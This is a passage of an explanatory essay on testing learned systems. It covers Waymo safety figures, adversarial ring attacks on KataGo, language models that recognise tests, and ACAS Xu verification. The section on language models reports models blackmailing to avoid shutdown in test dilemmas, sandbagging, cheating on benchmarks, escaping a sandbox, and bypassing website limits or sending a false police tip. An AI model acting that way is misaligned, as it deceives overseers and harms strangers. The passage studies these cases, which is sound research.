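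An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reached a similar conclusion after examining about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81 per cent fewer that caused injuries. In Austin, where the sample was small, their overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers'. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, adds that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes. Slower roads probably account for some of the difference in severity. The human average also includes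 drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the figures do not show how Waymo compares with a careful human driver.

As expected from the arithmetic, Waymo has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it does not report them separately. At the national rate in RAND's report, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance. Waymo also pools the results of all its software releases, because dividing the miles between them would weaken the statistics. The 82 per cent figure therefore covers all those releases together, and the one now on the road may be better or worse. The comparison covers only city streets, because Waymo had too few freeway miles to analyse.

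Nearly all of this evidence arrived after regulators had allowed the cars to carry passengers, so it supports their decision only in hindsight.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that one Waymo manager said the unusual cases on freeways "are different", and that another mentioned construction and police activity.

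Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled almost 3,900 cars in June to correct the software, and returned to freeways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*; CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic (Kelety 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it stopped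 freeway rides in its other markets too.

The problem went beyond these incidents. Later in November, Waymo recalled about 4,500 cars after 11 of them had entered closed freeway lanes since 1 October. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that three of the 11 did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo tried to keep its cars away from such closures by restricting where and when they could operate.

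The ban does not contradict the injury figures. Freeways were outside the comparison, and a car that drives between cones without hitting anyone adds nothing to a count of injuries. But a good average can also hide a dangerous weakness that does cause injuries, because the average is a weighted sum:

```
overall rate = share1*rate1 + share2*rate2 + ... + shareN*rateN
```

Each share is the fraction of miles that the car drives in one kind of situation, and each rate is its crash rate there. Suppose that one mile in a million runs past a closed lane, and that the car injures someone on one in ten of those miles. That would add 0.1 crashes per million miles and raise Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.77, still 80 per cent below the human figure, although no one would let a person with that record at closed lanes keep driving. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes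 a related criticism in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that overall safety statistics can make unusual cases seem less important.

Encounters with closed lanes therefore need to be counted separately. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car enters fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 encounters in a row without an error, all with the same software. That is far more practical than driving 275 million miles, and a simulator could provide many of the encounters. But the method requires someone to have thought of testing closed lanes and to have included enough kinds of closure.

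The three cars on Route 101 also show a weakness in assuming that trials are independent. Three human drivers approaching the same cones will probably not all misread them, but three cars running identical software may well do so. Every car that arrives can then make the same mistake until someone intervenes. Ten cars passing one closure therefore give much less evidence than one car passing ten different closures.

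The DMV acted on repeated incidents near construction workers, which continued after Waymo had taken corrective action, and this weighed against the company. The DMV did not base its action on a comparison with how often human drivers enter closed lanes, so none of this establishes that Waymo's cars are more dangerous on freeways than human drivers.

### Staged permits and safety cases

Since developers can't collect enough evidence before release, Kalra and Paddock recommended limited pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. California now has a similar system. Under the rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to offer a commercial service. Each stage requires at least 50,000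 miles of driving, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles.

By the 3/p rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the car has fewer than about 60 injury crashes per million miles, which is some 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. The mileage requirement can therefore expose a bad system but not establish that a system is as safe as a person. More of the evidence of safety has to come from the safety case, which the rules also require.

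A safety case is an assurance case, of the kind Rushby analysed, whose main claim is that a system is acceptably safe. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones about particular hazards and gives evidence for each. Waymo says it sets acceptance criteria in this way and checks every new release against them before putting it on the road. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that a useful claim must state which properties and conditions it covers, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. "Our cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes" is a claim about past driving on city streets, so "Our cars do not enter closed freeway lanes" needs different evidence, such as the results of those 3,000 encounters.

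This lets a developer combine road miles, simulation and analysis of the design, and shows a reviewer which evidence to re-examine after an update. It still requires judgement, because developers can overlook a hazard, or list one and still have too little evidence that the car handles it, as Waymo's experience with construction zones suggests. California's legal standard also leaves room for disagreement. The DMV must be satisfied that a car poses no "unreasonable risk", but the regulations do not define that term, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech points out.

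Staged deployment limits the damage when that judgement is wrong. The 2026 rules allow the DMV to restrict a fleet's size, locations, speed or weather conditions without shutting it down, and the November order stopped Waymo's driverless operation on freeways but allowed it to continue on city streets. However, part of the testing takes place among people who never agreed to it, including road workers in construction zones. To get the order lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Meanwhile, it has returned to the first stage on freeways, testing with trained specialists behind the wheel.

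## Go programs: finding a weakness, repairing it and finding another

The board game Go is good for studying how well retraining repairs a learned system, because researchers can attack a program, retrain it and attack it again over thousands of games without endangering anyone. They have done this since 2022 with KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The repairs largely stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat the repaired programs.

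### KataGo and an opponent trained to beat it

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills an opposing group's last liberty captures the group.

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, learned by playing against itself. For any position, its neural network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. The amount of search is set in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated that without search, the best KataGo network of the time played like a weak professional,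 and that with more than about 128 visits, it played better than any human.

Wang and colleagues built their attacker from similar software but trained it only to beat KataGo. The attacker started with random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When planning, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it began to win, they moved it to stronger versions and let KataGo search more. The attacker could only make legal moves, unlike someone who alters a photograph to fool a network.

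The first attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of its games after training with 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

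A second attacker, trained against the patched program, found a different weakness. It also beat KataGo without the patch, as the table shows.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but 10 million visits can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. In five positions the researchers examined, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, or about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker played poorly in general, ranking as a novice on a public server and losing to amateurs, so its wins over KataGo came from a specific weakness in KataGo.

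### The ring attack

The attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. The diagram shows a simplified position on a 9 by 9 board, with KataGo's stones as X and the attacker's as O. In real games, the attacker got KataGo to form such rings only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

```
. . . . . . . . .
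. . O O O O O . .
. O X X X X X O .
. O X . O O X O .
. O X O O O X O .
. O X O O . X O .
. O X X X X X O .
. . O O O O . . .
. . . . . . . . .
```

The ring has three liberties, two inside it and one outside at the bottom right. The two inside points are also the only liberties of the attacker's inner group. If it is KataGo's turn, it can save the ring by filling both inside points, which captures the inner group before the attacker can fill the ring's three liberties. If KataGo plays elsewhere, the attacker fills the outside point. If KataGo then fills either inside point, the attacker fills the other and captures the ring.

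Even a player with only a few months' experience might see this danger, but KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other programs have the weakness too. Other players have used ring attacks to beat several leading ones, and the attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two programs that the best human players almost never beat.

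### Three attempts at a repair

Wu began the first repair in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The project site *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023 KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1 per cent of games, even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47 per cent of games against the repaired network at 4,096 visits.

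Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later networks that had received more than twice as much of this training. They also tried two repairs of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining KataGo. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. The table gives the results of new attackers against these networks. The last column compares the total computing used to train each attacker, including its earlier versions, with the computing used to train the network it attacked.

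| Network under attack | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024, trained on further positions | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and retraining | 59% | 42% | 26% |

All three attackers used variants of the ring. Wu had added positions from the attacker in the first row to the training data before the May 2024 network. That attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits then fell from 65 to 3 per cent. The researchers needed only 293 GPU-days of further training to turn an older attacker into the one in the second row.

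The other repair changed the network's architecture. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. The original attacker won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. After about 410 more GPU-days of training, fewer than the 563 used to train the transformer, the attacker won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits, again by forming rings.

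Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. It got the December 2023 network to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. This "gift" attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but was much less effective against deeper search.

### Why the repairs did not spread

In *Go has been un-solved*, a 2023 online discussion, Wu offered an explanation for the original weakness. A convolutional network passes information from point to point, so it may count a group's liberties by passing running totals along the stones. This works for a line or a branching shape, because each liberty reaches a given stone by only one route. In a ring, the totals can travel both ways round and keep circulating. A stone in the diagram's ring could receive a count of the same three liberties from each side, giving a total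 of six, and the network would then overestimate the ring's safety.

When Wu edited positions to break the ring but kept their other important features, the misjudgement disappeared. He also estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games, so a method that fails on them would have done little harm to KataGo's results during training. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that the explanation was broadly right. The transformer's defeat is evidence that the convolutional design alone was not to blame, but the rarity of rings could still explain why both designs failed. Tseng and colleagues suspect that a program that practises only against itself gets too little experience of such positions.

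Retraining supplied more examples of rings, but rings differ in size, in how many liberties each group has, and in whether the inner group could survive by itself. Commenting on *Beyond the Board* in 2024, Wu pointed out that these features combine into an enormous number of situations, and that each attacker probably finds and exploits one or two of them. A person who understands that a ring can be captured can handle nearly all the variants. Tseng and colleagues found that the variants were about equally hard for a person to stop, but that training KataGo on some of them did not reliably protect it against others.

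Retraining most likely corrected KataGo's answers on certain kinds of ring without giving it the general concept. Retraining a language model on the tests it failed raises the same doubt. The gift attack suggests that KataGo lacks another concept. Wu found that changing the version of the repetition rule did not change KataGo's predictions in those positions, even though the rule decided the result.

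This interpretation rests mainly on how KataGo plays. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on pairs of nearly identical positions, only one of which contained a complete ring. A few of the 256 channels in layer 26 differed sharply, and retraining on ring positions had changed the same channels. This shows where the network responds to rings, but not what calculation goes wrong.

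The engineers who repaired the 787's wing join, by contrast, knew how it had failed, so their modification could help under any load that passed through the join in the same way. The closest equivalent in KataGo is the rule about passing, which worked in every position because the researchers could state the fault precisely and write code to prevent it. Nobody has published a comparable rule for rings of stones.

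### Whether more rounds would be enough

Repeated testing and repair did improve KataGo. After nine rounds, it beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. This answers a worry raised in *Go has been un-solved*, that a network might keep forgetting how to avoid rings in one corner of the board while learning to avoid them in another. Two other attackers, which had no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, won 81 and 91 per cent of games against the final network at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096 visits.

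The total computing used to produce the strongest ring attacker also rose, from 2,223 GPU-days in 2022 to 3,671 in 2024, while its win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 97 to 75 per cent. But the computing used to train KataGo nearly doubled over the same period, so attackers did not need a larger share of the computing its developers used. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as retraining KataGo to resist them. A developer who wants assurance needs enough computing for both, because someone has to find each weakness before an opponent does.

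It is also hard to know when to stop testing. A wing test has a required load, but the Go experiments have no equivalent. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did badly, which made the repaired networks look secure. The ninth attacker later beat all of those networks, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck on poor strategies. A failed attack can therefore reflect the limits of the attacker as much as the strength of the system.

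KataGo still plays far better than people in ordinary games, so these weaknesses matter little to a player who uses it to study. Enthusiasts and professionals used it for years without anyone reporting the ring weakness. But heavier repairs can reduce ordinary strength. The original 2022 network won 66 per cent of its games against the one that had gone through nine rounds of repair, with both using 4,096 visits.

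The reply is weaker when an opponent can choose the situation, as in war. These experiments are in one respect a harsher test than aircraft face, because no opponent searches for the gust most likely to break a wing. They are most relevant to military and security uses. They are less relevant to a car in ordinary traffic, although its training data may also contain few examples of rare road layouts.

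Tseng and colleagues think a full defence may still be possible, since resisting any one known attack takes little computation. They suggest finding ways to generate many different attacks with less computation, or training methods that generalise from fewer examples. Neither approach has yet produced a Go program that resists new attackers.

### Work since 2025

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024; final version 2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 recorded games by the original attacker, what they call the attack probability fell from 70 per cent for a purely convolutional network to 24 per cent for the combined one. This is a substantial improvement, but tests on recorded games do not measure how well the network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

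KataGo itself gained a transformer network in 2026. The game-analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers are here* that the new network makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This finding comes from ordinary analysis and doesn't show that the network can resist an attacker. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also played well until an attacker learned to beat it.

A similar pattern has appeared outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on a network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network almost eliminated its main weak point, but the attacker then found a new one. The retraining was still worthwhile, because it cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 per cent.

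As of December 2026, no published defence of a leading Go program appears to have withstood an attacker newly trained against it, and researchers have still not identified the faulty calculation behind the ring attack.

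## Language models that recognise when they are being tested

A language model's input can contain clues that it is being tested, such as an invented company or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave, and the model may behave differently as a result. This problem doesn't arise with a wing, which bends the same way on a test rig as in a storm, or with KataGo's network, which receives only the game as input. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. The term refers to a model's outputs and computations and does not imply consciousness. The ability matters most in tests of conduct, such as whether a model will deceive its user, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test can still pass.

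### How researchers measure recognition

The simplest method is to count how often a model says, unprompted, that it is being tested. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave early versions of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and to Apollo Research, a non-profit. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, gives their findings. In AISI's invented scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 made such remarks 16.6 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4 did so 3.5 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.1 1.6 per cent. In Apollo's tests, Sonnet 4.5 referred unambiguously to testing 58 per cent of the time and Opus 4.1 22 per cent. The two groups' figures for the same models differ so much that a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which scenarios were used.

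A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers can ask it directly whether a situation is a test or real use, and check the answer. When AISI did this, Sonnet 4.5 told the two apart about as well as earlier models, so it may have been no better at detecting tests, only more likely to mention them. Researchers can also look for signs of recognition in a model's activations.

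Recognition distorts a test only if it changes behaviour. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests, misbehaves at rate r in those, and misbehaves at rate u in the others. Then

```
measured rate = a*r + (1 - a)*u
```

If the model seldom suspects a test in real use, its rate of misbehaviour there will be close to u. Suppose it recognises 80 per cent of its tests and never misbehaves in those. A measured rate of 1 per cent across all tests then means u is 5 per cent.

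Under the 3/p rule, a thousand tests without a failure normally support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. If the model recognised 800 of them, the other 200 support only a limit of 1.5 per cent, and if it recognised all of them, the tests provide no evidence about u. The 1.5 per cent limit also assumes that recognised and unrecognised tests are otherwise alike, which is doubtful because the most extreme temptations are probably the easiest to recognise.

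### Suppressing recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tests its models in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model works as a company's assistant and learns that it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Earlier Claude models and several competitors were surprisingly likely to do so. Anthropic ran Sonnet 4.5 on about 52,000 prompts from an expanded set of such dilemmas, and the model acted deceptively twice. But it was much more likely than earlier models to consider that it might be in a test, which Anthropic said made its behaviour in realistic settings harder to predict. Apollo found no strategic deception by Sonnet 4.5, against up to 12 per cent for comparison models, but had a similar reservation because, in at least some cases, the model was more likely to be honest when its written reasoning showed that it had recognised the test.

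A correlation like that cannot show whether recognition caused the good behaviour, so Anthropic's researchers intervened in the model's activations. They looked for features, patterns of activation that represent particular concepts. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training and became active in a blackmail scenario. Researchers can suppress a feature by subtracting its pattern while the model runs:

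```
new activations = activations - strength * feature
```

This technique, called activation steering, leaves the scenario and the model's weights unchanged. With the features suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 remarked on testing much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. According to Longterm Wiki, the share of runs with such remarks fell from 80 per cent to between 0 and 40 per cent, and misbehaviour rose from 0 to between 1 and 9 per cent. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on Apollo's work, Hobbhahn (2025) says that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour.

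This is much better evidence than a correlation, but a feature for suspicious content may also help the model detect fraudulent emails or improper requests, so suppressing it could make the model less careful in general. Sonnet 4.5 still behaved well in more than 90 per cent of runs, though it continued to recognise some of the tests. Steering another model in a similar way reduced its remarks about testing but had little effect on its misbehaviour. Recognition therefore probably explains part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in tests, and the size of the effect seems to vary between models.

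### Models released in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are versions of one model with different safeguards. Both said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected a test, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

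Anthropic now also measures recognition by examining a model's internal workings. An investigator uses interpretability tools to review each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's internal treatment of the situation as a test appears connected to a particular choice it made. The table shows the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more alongside the results of a separate test in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and the models could complete most of the 1,800 scenarios only by escaping from it.

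| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more for test awareness | Scenarios in which the model used files or credentials outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |

Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness score, yet Mythos 5.1 left the sandbox about six times as often. This suggests that recognising tests does not account for the whole improvement, though the check is only rough because the two columns come from different tests.

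The audit figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). They have a serious gap, because Anthropic reports how often awareness influenced a choice but gives little or no estimate of whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore have an estimate related to a in the formula but cannot work out u. The post also criticises Anthropic's wording as too unclear to establish how common awareness was.

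*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured this effect. It put models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, then added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. On a wider set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws, and it sometimes misstated what its solutions did. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the large fall in Fable 5.2's cheating suggests that a low score in an obvious trap may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

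Other companies' models show the same trend. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The online essay *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo found its highest rate of remarks about testing in Meta's Muse Spark. In its written reasoning, Muse Spark named Apollo as a tester and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning tests that tempt a model to misbehave. Muse Spark also took covert actions and deliberately underperformed, so recognising tests did not always lead to good behaviour.

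### Training on cases like the test

When a test exposes a fault, the obvious response is to train the model on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this works for Anthropic's fictional dilemmas. It averaged misbehaviour over three of them: blackmail, sabotage of a competing AI's research, and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, the model in the table below, was trained on text collected before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that text could not have described the test.

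The researchers generated tens of thousands of new cases with the same structure. Each gave an AI system a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained Sonnet 4 on responses in which the system refused the unethical option. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
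|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the test results enough to look successful once the responses included reasons. But it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover many other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common overall.

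The finding also changes how we should interpret Sonnet 4.5's two deceptive actions in 52,000 prompts. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test. In situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Its excellent score was therefore partly due to training on similar dilemmas, separate from any effect of recognising the test.

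Boeing could retest the repaired 787 on the same rig because the repair had not been designed to pass that particular test, so the load still measured the strength of the join. A developer who trains a model on its failures can no longer rely on the test that found them, because a better score may show only that the model has learned those cases. The developer needs different tests, kept out of training, to find out whether the fault has gone. KataGo's developers met a similar problem, but an attacker could be retrained to search for what the repair had missed, whereas a fixed set of dilemmas does not adapt.

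The repair in the last row of the table did carry over to situations unlike its training cases. In those cases a person faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, whereas in the test Claude itself must act. This training matched the best score on the test with less than a twenty-fifth of the text, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of the separate audit. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and without that step the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

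Sonnet 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no examples of the model using tools. The researchers think that in the dilemmas it therefore fell back on what it had learned from other text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. As evidence, they found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

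Understanding the cause of a failure thus helps with models as it does with wings, but the diagnosis is much less exact for a model than for a metal join. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why some of their methods work. They add that Opus 4.5's score of zero on the dilemmas does not guarantee how it will behave in situations their tests do not cover.

### Claude on real websites

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that an outside partner built for Anthropic. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four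 separate runs. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

Anthropic disclosed these incidents in July and September 2026, then widened its review. After the first disclosures, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". In its August risk report, it attributed this change to greater uncertainty. On 9 October it reported further unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies.

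In most of the October cases, Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples. Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's online analysis tool, found a security flaw in the server and used it to finish its calculations. Mythos 5 used access tokens to reach public data that a local government charges for. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page.

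Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic's initial view was that the model had been producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam on 18 July, but Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, a delay that the police called unacceptable.

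Anthropic considered the practical harm minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. It also moved some tests offline and began to fix training environments that had rewarded models for working around restrictions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. When Anthropic tried new tools to detect and block unsafe actions, they stopped every reported case. This result is useful, but developers knew those cases in advance, so it is weaker evidence of how the tools would handle new ones.

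Engineers can test a wing until it breaks without endangering people outside the test hall. Testing a language model on the live internet gives it realistic surroundings but can harm strangers. Testing it offline protects them, but an imitation website may give the model more clues that it is being tested.

### What the tests still show

Evaluation awareness weakens good results more than bad ones. If a model blackmails someone in a test, its developer learns that the model can do so, even if the model had detected the test. How often it would do so otherwise is less certain, because a strange scenario can provoke misbehaviour that ordinary use would not. AISI warned that the rates it measured were useful for comparing models but did not indicate how often the behaviour would occur in normal use.

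Tests of ability are also fairly reliable, since recognising a test does not in itself give a model the skill to pass it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, and an engineer at Mozilla said that the model roughly doubled its predecessor's results in scans of Mozilla's Firefox browser. A small review of Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 for dangerous abilities found no sign of deception or evaluation awareness.

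A model's score can understate or overstate the ability a test is meant to measure. Apollo found evidence that Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed when the test materials suggested that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and used considerable skill to obtain and decrypt the answers instead of finding the information through research.

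### More realistic tests

The most direct remedy is to remove the clues that reveal a test. Anthropic said it withheld full results on its fictional dilemmas for Haiku 4.5 because they were many similar variants of three extreme scenarios, and the model often said that it was in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). More varied and ordinary scenarios should be harder to recognise. Longterm Wiki reports that a realism filter in Petri 2.0, an automated auditing tool, reduced evaluation awareness by 47.3 per cent, and that OpenAI found far lower awareness in tests based on real use of its products. Ivanov reports building tests of covert misbehaviour, called LURE, that models could not distinguish from real use.

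Such a result applies only to the models that took part, and a later model may detect clues that they missed. Some situations are also hard to disguise. A real opportunity to blackmail an executive would be rare and peculiar, so even a realistic test of it would look suspicious. Developers can partly avoid this difficulty by studying actual use. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used another model to check about 10 per cent of Sonnet 4.5's actions in the company's own programming work, and found no increase in worrying behaviour. This check covered only the situations that came up in that work.

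Ivanov points out that a model's test results can still represent its ordinary behaviour if it suspects a test as often in real use as during testing. Anthropic asks for something similar in its constitution, that Claude behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Developers can check for this consistency by running the same scenario with and without a statement that it is a test, as in the experiment on Fable 5.2. A difference in the model's behaviour exposes a problem, but matching rates may only mean that it recognised the test both times.

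## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: proof instead of testing

Even a realistic test covers only the inputs that testers try. Formal verification can cover every input in a stated range, if the network is small enough and someone can state exactly what it must do. The standard example is a research prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. In 2017 researchers proved that the prototype's networks have many useful properties, but others later showed that the system as a whole could still steer an aircraft into a collision.

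### From a table to 45 networks

Once a second, ACAS Xu compares the aircraft's position with that of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and gives one of five advisories. It can report "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, or advise a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

The original design looked up its advice in a table that engineers had calculated from a mathematical model of encounters. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that even a thinned-out table, with scores for the five advisories in 120 million situations, took up more than 2 gigabytes. That was too much for existing certified aircraft computers, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. They trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to reproduce the scores. The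 network chose the same advisory as the table in 98 per cent of the situations, but took 50 times as long to run.

Dividing the work among 45 small networks solved the speed problem. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). That leaves five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. In 10 million simulated encounters, aircraft using the networks had 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, and aircraft using the table had 1.47.

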